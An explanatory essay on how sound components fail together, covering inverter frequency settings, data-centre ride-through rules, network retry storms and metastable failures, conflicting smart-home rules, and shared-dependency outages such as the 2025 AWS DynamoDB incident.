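By the end of 2011, Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity, much of it on local networks. On a sunny day, a rise in grid frequency to 50.2 Hz could have disconnected far more than 3,000 megawatts at once, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's fast reserves are sized to cover. This would have turned a modest power surplus into a severe shortage. If the inverters had then reconnected together as frequency fell, they could have started the sequence again. Each inverter was working correctly, so replacing one with a more reliable model that followed the same rule would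 not have reduced the risk.

New inverters follow a gentler rule that reduces output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 Hz, up to 51.5 Hz. At 50.7 Hz, for example, they produce 20% less. With this rule, the same fleet steadies the grid because a small rise in frequency causes only a small reduction in output.

The System Stability Ordinance of 2012 dealt with the inverters already on people's roofs. It required grid operators to have the older systems above 10 kilowatts retrofitted, about 315,000 installations in all. Technicians set inverters to reduce their output gradually if they were capable of it. They gave the others cut-off frequencies spread over a range, so that they would no longer all disconnect at the same frequency. Electricity customers paid for the retrofits through grid charges and the renewable energy surcharge.

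Germany made the change before the simultaneous cut-off had ever happened, but it took a law and several years of site visits, even though often only a single number had to be changed. The retrofit dealt only with frequency. Rooftop inverters can still share voltage limits, as those that disconnected in Iberia in 2025 did.

### Why data centres leave early

The data centres' owners have good reasons for their settings. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon, explains in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that switching to batteries costs an owner practically nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power can cost a great deal. That makes a cautious threshold the obvious choice. Batteries last only a short time, so it is also prudent to start the generators after several dips, before the batteries run down. The industry copied successful designs, including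 their settings, from one campus to the next.

Protecting the equipment is another reason. *Data center A Good Grid Citizen* (2025), from the UPS maker Eaton, recommends that a UPS keep drawing power from the grid while voltage is above 50% of normal, but disconnect below that. Eaton explains that voltage often overshoots just after a deep fault clears, and the overshoot could reach the circuits that supply the computers. The battery would power the computers until the load returned to the grid, within a second or so. Disconnecting briefly is therefore compatible with ride-through, and the problems come from sites that stay disconnected.

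PJM's staff are less sympathetic. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, told the meeting on the 2026 event that the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early, PJM Inside Lines reports. The disagreement is mostly about who bears the cost. An owner pays for crashed servers but not for the frequency and voltage swings that a sudden disconnection causes, so an owner who considers only the building will choose settings that disconnect it too readily for the good of the grid. *Large Load Disturbance Events*, from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), draws a parallel with the 2003 blackout, in which protection settings that made sense for each generator on its own combined to remove huge amounts of generation.

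According to POWER, changing the settings takes only tuning in some buildings, but others need changes to vendor firmware that was never meant to be adjusted in this way, or new equipment that takes years to arrive. Some of the existing stock cannot ride through at all. Owners would also have to share their settings with grid planners, install fault recorders, and test the site by raising and lowering its supply voltage by 10% while the computers are running. Savalia does not estimate the total cost, and he works for a large owner, so he has an interest in how the rules turn out. But he wants to remove the counters that keep a campus off the grid for hours, which is a significant concession.

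He also asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, which seems reasonable, because a data-centre engineer cannot choose a sensible count without knowing how many dips a normal fault produces. Utilities could also change the sequences themselves. After the 2024 event, NERC advised them to consider the possible loss of load when they configure reclosing. The nearly identical intervals in 2026 suggest that the sequence on this line, at least, had stayed much the same.

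### The rules that followed

After several disturbances had each removed more than 1,000 megawatts of large loads from the grid, NERC first issued an alert recommending better practices. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with data centres. A later alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on 4 May, therefore set out seven actions, which are not mandatory, but required companies to report on their progress by 3 August.

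When data centres share settings, planners applying the N-1 rule need to treat a fault and everything that responds to it as a single event. In Virginia, one line fault removed dozens of sites' worth of load. Checking only that the grid survives the loss of any one data centre would miss such an event. NERC now asks planners to identify faults that could trigger these collective losses and include them in their studies. Planners need the relay and UPS settings to do this, and should treat a change of settings as a change to the facility that may call for a new study.

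Texas was quicker to impose ride-through. The state's utility regulator approved a rule for the grid operator ERCOT on 9 July 2026, effective 1 August. Large computing sites must stay connected through specified voltage dips and, in most cases, return to at least 90% of their previous consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. But Egan and Choi (2026) note in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* that the rule exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, among others. ERCOT will not fully enforce the part covering dips to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage until 2028. The rule therefore exempts many existing sites, which are the equivalent of the older inverters that Germany had found to be the main problem.

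FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) sets the national deadlines. The order (docket RD26-7-000) is dated 16 July, six days before the second Virginia event. It requires NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. (Henry gives the second date as 31 March, which contradicts the order.) The first standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's earlier draft threshold was 20 megawatts at 60 kilovolts. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November.

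These first standards cover matters such as connection requirements and modelling data. They do not set a minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027. PJM has therefore proposed its own requirements for the region where both events happened. These would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would generally have one year to comply (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such loads and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030.

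A ride-through requirement is usually a table of voltages and times. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) would require a site to stay connected for 2 seconds at 80–90% of normal voltage, 0.5 seconds at 50–80%, and 0.25 seconds below 50%. At the lowest voltages, the site may cut its consumption as far as necessary, provided consumption returns to at least 90% within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

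The table alone would not have prevented the 2024 loss. The longest dip lasted 0.066 seconds, so a site could have met the requirement for every dip and still disconnected at the third because of its counter. The draft therefore also forbids sites from disconnecting solely because they have counted a certain number of dips. A site whose equipment makes a counter unavoidable must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 sequence had six dips in 82 seconds. Dominion has a similar requirement, for six reclosing attempts of 0.05 to 0.07 seconds each.

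PJM Inside Lines states that the proposed requirements would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if the data centres had followed them. This is likely true of the first wave, because the reclosing closely matched that of 2024. The second wave is harder to judge until investigators determine its cause. If the cause was high voltage, the requirements would have helped only while the voltage stayed within the required range, which extends to 110% of normal indefinitely and to 120% for one second.

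A common minimum can also become the next shared setting. If every owner programmes exactly 0.25 seconds for the deepest dips, a fault that lasts 0.3 seconds because a breaker sticks will still disconnect all their sites at once. NERC's May alert partly addresses this by asking utilities to work with customers to get as much ride-through as the equipment can provide. Because equipment limits vary, sites that went beyond the minimum would be less likely to disconnect at the same moment.

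## How messages and retries overload a network

Devices on a data network affect one another through traffic, much as devices on a power grid do through voltage and frequency. Each cable can carry only so many messages and each device can process only so many, so one device that sends too many can disable others that are working properly.

### Two frozen pump controllers

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama. These pumps drive water through the reactor core, and losing them at high power can make a boiling-water reactor unstable. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, as plant procedures required. The controllers that set the pumps' speed had stopped responding, and operators had to switch the controllers off and on again before the pumps would restart.

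NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), a notice from the US nuclear regulator, attributes the failure to excessive traffic on the plant's data network. Some messages on such a network are broadcast to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. At 10 megabits a second, the plant's network could carry almost 15,000 of the smallest messages every second, which leaves a device 67 microseconds for each. Staff tested the pump controllers and confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to freeze them.

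The plant's owner could not determine where the traffic came from. A PLC in the water-treatment system had failed at the same time as the pump controllers, despite having a built-in backup. The PLC may have flooded the network, since the NRC knew of cases in which a memory fault had made a device transmit continuously. Or another source may have flooded both the PLC and the pump controllers. Information from the PLC's maker supported the second explanation but was not conclusive.

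Either way, the two pumps shared a network, so having two gave no protection against this fault. None of the frozen devices belonged to the plant's safety systems, though the NRC considered the event an unnecessary challenge to those systems. The owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor. Its longer-term fix was to use firewalls to limit the traffic reaching the controllers.

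### The query that circulated for days

In early May 2013, a flood of messages spread through control networks in southern Germany and Austria. The power stayed on, but operators struggled to get readings from their equipment. In Austria they had to suspend automatic control of the grid and run it by hand, according to an article in Truppendienst (2014), the Austrian army's journal.

The fullest description of the mechanism is in NettedAutomation's blog post *Could a Counter Interrogation Service bring the European Power or Gas Networks* (2013), which draws on a report from experts involved. A control centre broadcast a "counter interrogation", a command for field devices to send their meter readings. Utilities broadcast this command so that every device records its reading at the same moment. Each device should then reply only to the control centre. NettedAutomation infers that one device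 broadcast its reply instead, and that the network contained a loop.

The loop matters because a station that receives a broadcast passes it on over all its other links. If the network is shaped like a tree, the message reaches the ends of the branches and stops. But suppose three stations, A, B and C, are each linked to the other two. A sends a broadcast to B and C. B passes its copy to C, and C passes its copy to B. Both then pass the copies back to A, which sends them round again. Unless the stations recognise duplicates or limit how often they forward a message, two copies circulate for ever.

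With more links, the copies also multiply. If four stations are all linked to one another, each arriving copy produces two more, so the first three copies become six, then 12, and after 20 steps more than 1.5 million. In branching-process terms, λ is 1 for the triangle and 2 for the four stations. The copies stop multiplying only when the links are full, and by then ordinary messages are being lost too.

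According to the investigation report, as quoted by Saurugg in *Smart New World*, nobody had removed the loops because operators had connected their control networks over the years in complex meshes that no single operator could see in full. The communication standard, however, had been designed for hierarchical networks. Saurugg, who also wrote the Truppendienst article, presents the incident as one in which everything conformed to the standard. But the report states that operators had *until then* been able to assume standard-conforming behaviour from every component, which suggests that at least one had not conformed. The original command was valid, but the incident is probably not a pure case of sound parts failing in combination.

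The cause and duration of the disruption are also uncertain. Schölnast (2024), in *Hacking Smart Meters*, places the start in the German state of Baden-Württemberg but reports only rumours about the cause. One rumour is that a test spread beyond a poorly isolated test system, and the other is that someone attacked the network. The test explanation is better supported, because NettedAutomation, writing only three months after the event, also describes a test, of a new control centre. Truppendienst adds that the command came from a gas network. Saurugg dates the disruption to 2 and 3 May, while Schölnast has it continue until 7 May, when a hastily written software update for the gateways stopped it.

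Operators could reduce the traffic by disconnecting from neighbouring networks, but this also cut off some of the information they needed to run the grid. By August, according to NettedAutomation, they had still not found the device that caused the trouble. The post recommends a newer standard under which the control centre tells devices an hour or two in advance when to record their readings and collects the results later. That would avoid the burst of simultaneous messages.

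### 700,000 routers and one time server

On the morning of 14 May 2003, traffic into the University of Wisconsin–Madison rose far above its usual peak of 40,000 packets a second. The extra packets were requests to the university's public time server, which computers use to set their clocks. Staff thought the flood was an attack, according to a University of Wisconsin report (2003) by Dave Plonka, who investigated it. They blocked the requests before they reached the campus and expected the flood to subside within hours. A month later, it had exceeded 250,000 packets a second and was still growing.

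The requests came from Netgear home routers, whose software had the server's address built in. Each router requested the time once a second until it received an answer, and then at intervals of a minute to a day, depending on the model. By blocking the requests, the university had kept the routers sending them every second.

Netgear had made 707,147 of these routers. If all of them were running and received answers, and each asked every ten minutes, they would send about 1,200 requests a second. If they received no answers, the same routers would send 600 times as many, 707,000 requests or some 430 megabits a second.

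The university therefore went back to answering the requests, and most of the routers slowed down. Hundreds kept sending a request every second, apparently because the replies never reached them. In August another wave grew to about 100,000 packets a second before it subsided. The university could not retire the server, because the flood would have returned. One option was to give up as many as 4,096 internet addresses so that other networks would stop delivering the requests.

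Netgear released corrected software, but neither the company nor the university expected many owners to install it, since their routers seemed to work. Plonka guessed that half the routers would still be in use after five years. He also rejected sending them a false time to get their owners' attention, because few owners would have noticed and other people relied on the server. According to *The Rising Tide*, a clock-setting program had overwhelmed a web server at Trinity College Dublin a year earlier with about 420 requests a second, and sending a false time greatly reduced the requests.

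Light Blue Touchpaper's *When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)* describes a further danger in the Netgear design. After a network outage, so many routers would be asking at once that the congestion would destroy the answers, and the congestion could then continue for hours with the network itself repaired. (The post gives the interval between attempts as five seconds, but Plonka observed about one request per second from many routers.)

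### Why the overload outlasts its trigger

An overload that continues in this way is a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term for large computing systems. Brooker (2021) objects that the paper overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such problems. That is a fair point about the history, but the common framework makes it easier to see that the failures software engineers had been calling retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion have the same structure.

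*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) develops the framework in terms of load and capacity. In one example, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests. The system can now serve 3,000 requests a second, because only 300 reach the database. This is efficient, but it puts the system in a "vulnerable state", in which it can handle its normal load but may be unable to recover from an overload.

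Suppose the trigger is a restart that empties the cache. All 3,000 requests now go to the database, which is far too slow to handle them, so they time out. The cache normally fills up with the database's answers, but requests that time out provide none. This creates a sustaining loop in which the cache stays empty and the next requests go to the database as well. The restart may have taken only seconds, but the loop keeps the database overloaded even after the cache is working again. Engineers have to break the loop, usually by turning requests away until the cache has filled.

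A trigger can raise the load, as a sudden crowd of users does, or lower the capacity, as the restart did. The loop can also do either, and at Twitter it lowered capacity. The service's programs regularly pause to free memory they no longer need. During a load test on a busy day, requests queued up and filled the memory, so the programs spent longer freeing it, which slowed their work and lengthened the queue. Engineers had to cut the load several times before the success rate stopped falling.

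The 2013 message flood had the same structure, since the original query ended almost at once and the copies sustained one another. The Wisconsin flood is a less clear example because the block that acted as its trigger stayed in place, and most of the routers slowed down once the university removed it.

### The retry calculation

Retries are the simplest sustaining loop to calculate. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and its clients (the devices that send the requests) wait one second for an answer and try each request up to three times. New requests arrive at 700 a second. Normally, every request succeeds on the first attempt, and 30% of the server's capacity is unused.

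Now the server pauses for five seconds. After one second, the clients start resending their requests. From the third second, each second brings 700 new requests, 700 second attempts and 700 third attempts, or 2,100 in all. By the end of the pause, 8,400 requests are waiting in the server's queue.

The server then resumes at full speed, but it would need 8.4 seconds to work through that queue, and clients wait only one. Every answer reaches a client that has stopped waiting, so clients continue to try three times. The server completes 1,000 requests a second while 2,100 arrive, and the queue grows by 1,100 a second until it is full. The server stays fully busy without answering any client in time for as long as new requests arrive at the same rate. On these assumptions, even a pause of 1.5 seconds is enough to start this failure.

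With 300 new requests a second, the same five-second pause does no lasting harm. The load never exceeds 900 requests a second, so the queue shrinks by at least 100 a second. The queue starts at 3,600 requests. After about 26 seconds, it is short enough for answers to arrive in time. The retries then stop, and the rest of the queue clears quickly.

The boundary is the server's capacity divided by the largest possible amplification:

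L < C / w

where L is the rate of new requests, C the capacity and w the greatest number of attempts per request. Here it is 1,000 / 3, or about 333 requests a second. Huang and colleagues prove that a system below this limit always recovers once the trigger is gone. (In their full version, the divisor also includes any loss of capacity that the loop causes.) With two attempts per request, the limit is 500. With unlimited attempts there is no safe load at all. Layers of retries multiply, so if a phone app tries three times and the maker's server tries its database three times on each occasion, one tap can cause nine attempts. The limit for a database with the same capacity is then 111.

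A load above the limit does not always cause a collapse. The server in the example collapses because it works through old requests in order, so it spends time on clients that are no longer waiting. If it rejected the excess immediately and answered 1,000 requests a second on time, it would have more than enough capacity for the 700 new ones, and the overload would fade. Huang and colleagues show that a system also recovers if the amplification reached during the trigger stays below C / L, which is 1.43 here. An engineer may therefore prevent the collapse by ending the trigger before many clients have begun to retry. The calculation is harder for real services. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

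Once the loop is running, it continues even at the normal load of 700 requests a second. The operator can stop it by turning away more than half of the new requests, so that fewer than 333 a second get in, and waiting for the queue to clear. Stopping all retries would also work, because the load would drop to 700, but allowing one retry per request would leave it at 1,400, which is still too high. Operators therefore commonly limit retries and lengthen the pauses between them as a precaution. A robotaxi fleet's remote assistance staff could be overloaded in the same way if waiting cars repeat their requests.

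### How common metastable failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies and identified 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, were a trigger in about 45% of the failures, and surges in load were a trigger in about 35%. Many failures had more than one trigger.

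These numbers do not give a reliable rate because companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, the reports often leave out the details that would identify a loop, and the researchers relied on their own judgement in several cases. Metastable failures appear to be a small share of all incidents but a considerable share of the worst ones. They account for at least four of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. They most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one outage at IBM lasted more than three days.

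One of the four Amazon outages, in December 2021, began when a planned capacity expansion exposed a hidden bug and caused a surge of traffic on an internal network. Connections timed out, and the retries added to the congestion. The outage lasted more than nine hours and disrupted airlines, payment systems and household appliances. Part of Amazon's cloud became overloaded in a similar way during the October 2025 outage.

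Engineers often begin by undoing the trigger, such as by reversing a configuration change. This is sensible while the system can still recover unaided, but it is not enough once a feedback loop has formed. In over half of the surveyed incidents, engineers also had to shed load. They could not easily tell how much load to remove without knowing what sustained the overload, and Huang and colleagues link this difficulty to long recoveries and drastic steps such as restarting servers.

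## How smart-home rules interfere with each other

Devices can also disable one another without any overload when the rules controlling them conflict. Conflicts arise easily at home because different people add rules at different times, and usually nobody checks the whole set.

A trigger-action rule performs an action when a trigger occurs, such as opening the windows when smoke is detected. Many platforms also allow a condition, such as "if it is dark" in the rule "when the front door opens, if it is dark, turn on the hall light". Residents can write rules through a service such as IFTTT ("If This Then That"), which links devices with online services and where rules are called applets. They can also install ready-made apps on a platform such as Samsung's SmartThings, where one app may contain several rules.

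### Interaction through the room

In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Wang, Datta and colleagues distinguish two ways in which one rule can set off another. In explicit chaining, the first rule's action is the second rule's trigger. For example, one rule unlocks a door, and another sends a text message whenever the door unlocks. In implicit chaining, the first rule's action changes the surroundings, and that change triggers the second rule. For example, one rule turns on a heater, the room warms up, and the higher temperature triggers another rule that opens a window. The heater and the window exchange no messages, and neither rule mentions the other device.

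Light, sound, moisture and movement can link devices in the same way. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe a rule that runs a robot vacuum on a schedule in an empty flat. The vacuum sets off the motion sensor in the hall, a second rule then marks the flat as occupied, and a third unlocks the front door. Wiring can also link devices. If a security camera draws its power through a smart plug, a rule that turns off the plug at night to save energy also turns off the camera. In both cases, someone who read only the rules would find nothing wrong.

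### Four kinds of conflict

Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, treat a rule as a trigger, a condition and an action. Two rules interfere if the action of one affects any part of the other. The paper defines seven types of interference, most of which fit four broader patterns.

| Pattern | How it arises | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite commands | Both rules run at once and their actions contradict each other | When the television comes on, one rule opens the window if the room is hot and another closes it if it is raining |
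| Chain | The action of one rule triggers the other | The owner turns on the television remotely before getting home, which opens the window of an empty house |
| Loop | Each rule triggers the other | Lamps turn on when the room is darker than 30 lux and off when it is brighter than 50, and the lamps themselves make the difference |
| Disabled condition | The action of one rule makes the other's condition false | A break-in detector works only while a floor lamp is on, and another rule turns the lamp off at bedtime |

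Chi and colleagues tested the first example with two apps that controlled the same window switch. On some runs the switch only turned on or only turned off, and on others it did both, in either order. The window's final position was therefore unpredictable, even though neither rule was ambiguous. Rules that control different devices can also conflict, as when one heats a room and another opens its window to let in light.

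A chain can undo its own first step. If turning on an air conditioner pushes the home's power use above a limit, an energy-saving rule may immediately turn it off again. The Virginia power line's reclosing and the data centres' dip counters also formed a chain, linked by voltage.

Yu and Liu (2021) found nine more types of interaction that arise from timing features, such as delays and rules that run at the same time, and confirmed them on two commercial platforms.

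### How a leak detector can stop the sprinklers

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) gives an example with two apps. The first sounds an alarm and opens the sprinklers' water valve when it detects a fire. The second closes the valve when a moisture sensor detects a leak. Suppose both apps are running when a fire breaks out.

| Step | What happens | Smoke detector | Valve | Moisture sensor |
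|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal day | Clear | Closed | Dry |
| 1 | A fire starts | Smoke | Closed | Dry |
| 2 | The smoke app opens the valve | Smoke | Open | Dry |
| 3 | Sprinkler water reaches the floor | Smoke | Open | Wet |
| 4 | The leak app closes the valve | Smoke | Closed | Wet |

The sprinklers are now off and the fire is still burning. The smoke app responds only when the detector's reading changes, and the reading has been "smoke" since step 1, so nothing reopens the valve. Both apps have worked as designed. Once someone has noticed the sequence, the repair is simple, because the leak rule only needs to check that there is no smoke.

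Model checking can find such sequences automatically. A program explores the states that a system can reach and, if one of them breaks a stated requirement, lists the steps that led there. Three devices with two states each have eight combinations, but each further device doubles the number, so 30 devices have more than a billion. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *IoTSan*, timed their model checker on five related apps and ten devices. It took about seven seconds to check sequences of six events and more than 23 hours to check sequences of 11. In practice, such tools therefore search only part of the possibilities, and finding no violation does not prove that a system is safe. Somebody also has to decide which states count as harmful, which in industry is part of hazard analysis for whole systems.

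### What the searches found

Nguyen and colleagues checked 150 SmartThings apps against 45 safety requirements, such as keeping the main door locked when nobody is home. Because an app's behavior depends on the devices its owner connects to it, the researchers set up six groups of 25 apps themselves and asked seven student volunteers to each set up ten smaller groups. Their tool found 147 violations in these 76 configurations. It attributed 135 to interactions between apps and 12 to failed devices or lost messages. The interactions included 86 unsafe physical states, 27 cases of conflicting commands and 22 of repeated commands, such as telling a light twice to turn on.

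The longest chain involved four apps. When the lights went out at night, the Good Night app changed the home's mode, which triggered the Unlock Door app to unlock the main door while people were asleep. Unlock Door's description suggests that it acts only when a user asks it to, so the failure was partly due to the app itself.

Some of the other violations are not really interactions. An app called Energy Saver could by itself turn off a heater on a cold night. In 21 of the volunteers' configurations, a heater and an air conditioner ran at the same time. A likely reason is that five of the seven volunteers had misread the description of a thermostat app and connected it to both devices, although it is meant to control only one.

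Celik and colleagues examined 65 SmartThings apps, 35 from the official collection and 30 from a user forum. Nine, all from the forum, broke a safety requirement on their own. They then checked 28 groups of apps that a user might install together. Three groups, with 17 apps in total, violated requirements in combination. All three included official apps that had passed Samsung's review. In one group, two official apps sent opposite commands to the same switch when a door or window sensor opened. Samsung's review of individual apps had apparently worked well for faults within a single app, but it could not detect conflicts between apps.

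Celik and colleagues also asked on the forum whether the nine individual apps behaved as users expected, and received eight answers. One app sounded an alarm when its flood sensor was dry. This can be useful despite looking like a mistake, as one user had used the sensor at Christmas to find out when the trees needed water. Another user pointed out that lights flashing on and off in an empty house could make it look occupied. Only the resident knows whether a state that a checker finds reachable is unwanted.

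Chi and colleagues compared all 4,005 pairs of 90 SmartThings apps and found that many could interfere. For example, one app locks the door when the owner leaves, and another has a button that switches appliances and locks to their opposite state. An owner who leaves and then taps the button to lock up will unlock the door, because the first app has already locked it. If the button always locked the door, the door would end up locked whichever app acted first. The researchers assumed that two apps using the same type of device control the same device, so their method finds conflicts that are possible but would not occur in many homes.

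IFTTT publishes how many people have installed each applet, but not which applets each person has. Wang and colleagues therefore assembled artificial sets of 2 to 60 rules from 315,393 applets, favouring popular ones. They used the applets' descriptions to infer which actions could set off which triggers. When they checked these sets in 2019, 66% had at least one problem. The most common was two rules that do the same thing, which often matters little. Among authors who had published at least ten applets, about one in five would have a more serious problem than duplication if they used all of their own applets.

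Two of the applets formed a loop involving only a phone and a calendar. One called the user whenever an appointment appeared in the calendar, and the other added an appointment whenever the user missed a call. If the user ignored the calls, they would keep coming and fill the calendar with meaningless appointments.

High percentages are to be expected in large sets, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. A home with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a probability p of conflicting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict is

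1 − (1 − p)^(n(n−1)/2)

If the chance p that any two rules conflict is 0.003, a home with ten rules has 45 pairs and a 13% chance of at least one conflict. A home with 26 rules has 325 pairs and a 62% chance. The value of p is illustrative, but the 26 comes from *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, in which Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) found that 28 active users had an average of 26 applets each.

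### How many conflicts cause harm

None of these studies showed that the interactions it counted had harmed anyone in a real home. Nguyen et al. and Celik et al. counted violations in models of the apps, and Wang et al. counted them in artificial rule sets. Chi et al. went furthest, reproducing some conflicts in a simulator and on devices they had bought.

Harm may still be common, because nobody investigates a household malfunction the way NERC investigates the loss of a data centre. A resident who finds the window open in the rain will probably delete a rule and tell no one. But the tools probably also flag too much. Wang and colleagues assumed that whenever an action could affect a trigger through the surroundings, it would, so a heater would always warm the room enough to open a window set to open at 30 °C. In most homes the heater would stop long before that, and the window rule would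 never run. Wang and colleagues also note that the problems they found may be absent from real homes.

Cobb and colleagues provide some evidence of how much flagged risks can outnumber realistic ones, though they studied single rules, not interactions. They collected 732 applets that their 28 participants had installed. An automated analysis flagged 57% of these rules because they might leak private information or let an outsider control something. The researchers then considered what each rule was for and who could see or trigger it. They found that just over 3% of all the rules could realistically leak harmful information and 8.6% carried a serious risk of outside control. Together, these make up at most about a fifth of the flagged rules. The participants came from home-automation forums and 27 of them were men, so other households may differ.

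### Rules and language models

Language models can help find conflicts between rules, provided they know how the home is laid out. Marghalani and colleagues built 70 simulated apartments with 203 rules adapted from public collections, and 88 of those rules were involved in a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, found 42 of the 88 from the text of the rules alone, with 14 false alarms. When the researchers added a map of each device's location and physical effects, it found 70, with 20 false alarms. It still missed about half of the conflicts that arose through temperature, light or air.

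Adding seven worked examples to the instructions raised the number of conflicts found to 79, with no false alarms. But the researchers tested this version on the same 203 rules that had revealed the model's errors, so it may do less well in other homes. Newer models may need fewer examples, but they would still need the map, because they couldn't work out from the rules which plug the camera uses.

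*From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play the resident of a simulated home. The model receives the time, temperature, humidity and a list of seven devices, and decides how to set each one. A separate program checks the results against ten rules, for example that the heater and the air conditioner never run together. The models are Vicuna and Llama 2, which are old and weak by current standards. They also receive two sample answers, written by GPT-4, to imitate. One of these sets the heater and the air conditioner sensibly, but it puts the room at 0 °C when it explains why the heater should be on and at 16 °C when it explains why the air conditioner should be off.

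Neither study compares rules written by models with rules written by people, so it is unclear which conflict more often. A model can read every existing rule before it adds another, which should help it avoid conflicts. AutoIoT, a 2024 system that Marghalani and colleagues cite, uses a language model to generate rules and combines this with formal verification. But a resident who can get 20 new rules by asking for them will probably end up with more rules, and so many more pairs that could conflict. If a model operates the devices directly, as in the simulation by Li and colleagues, there is no complete set of rules to check in advance, so testers have to run the model in many situations and observe what it does.

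## How shared services, updates and flaws stop many devices

Conflicting rules in one home affect only that home. But most smart-home devices also depend on services and software shared by every device of the same model, and a fault in either can affect all their owners at once.

A thermostat in Lisbon and another in Helsinki may look up the maker's server under the same internet address. They may prove their identity with certificates (digital documents signed by a trusted issuer) that trace back to the same issuer. They install the same updates, and they may have left the factory with the same password. Makers do this because one design is much cheaper to test and repair than many. However, a fault in anything the thermostats share can affect both, no matter how far apart they are.

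Average reliability figures don't show whether devices fail together, as the two pumps that shared a faulty controller did. If each of a million thermostats is out of order for nearly nine hours a year and the causes are unrelated, about 1,000 are out of order at any moment. If the only cause is failure of the maker's server, all million stop together for those hours.

### The address record that Amazon's software deleted

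Late on 19 October 2025, programs across the internet lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in northern Virginia. DynamoDB's entry had gone blank in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a server's name into a numerical address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

The entry has to change often because AWS adds machines and takes faulty ones out of service. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. Afterwards, it deletes plans much older than the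 one it has just applied.

That night, one Enactor (A) was unusually slow while another (B) ran at normal speed. The plan numbers below are invented.

| Step | What happens | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks that plan 10 is newer than the plan in use, then runs into delays | 9 |
| 2 | B applies plan 30 | 30 |
| 3 | A, relying on its earlier check, applies plan 10 | 10 |
| 4 | B's clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is so old | None |

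The last step removed every address from the entry. It also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Both the check and the clean-up are sensible, but the check ran too early to prevent step 3. A single Enactor working through the plans in order would not have had this problem, which arose because AWS had added redundant Enactors to make the service more reliable.

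Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the entry at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. The disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer because other services had fallen behind. The software that manages AWS's rented servers has to renew a "lease" on each physical machine every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many leases had run out by the time the database came back, and the software tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, then rejoined the queue. This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers held back new requests and restarted some of the managing machines, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were in place.

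New servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a connection. An automatic health check tested these servers too early, got no answer and took working capacity out of service, like a protection device with too tight a setting. Engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36, and AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove.

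The devices in people's homes and the servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. But Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers stopped responding, and some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds could not change the temperature or lower the raised end. Eight Sleep later added Bluetooth control, which works without a server.

The outage also prevented some customers of an AWS data service from logging in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. The December 2021 outage had already given them a reason to keep copies elsewhere, because it struck the same region (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

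### An expired certificate and a satellite network

A shared dependency can also fail on a date set years earlier. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, and Chromecast Audio devices began to show an "untrusted device" error. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) links the error to an intermediate certificate, which is used to verify the certificates in individual devices and which expired that day after ten years. Once it expired, every device that relied on it failed the identity check, although nothing in the device had changed.

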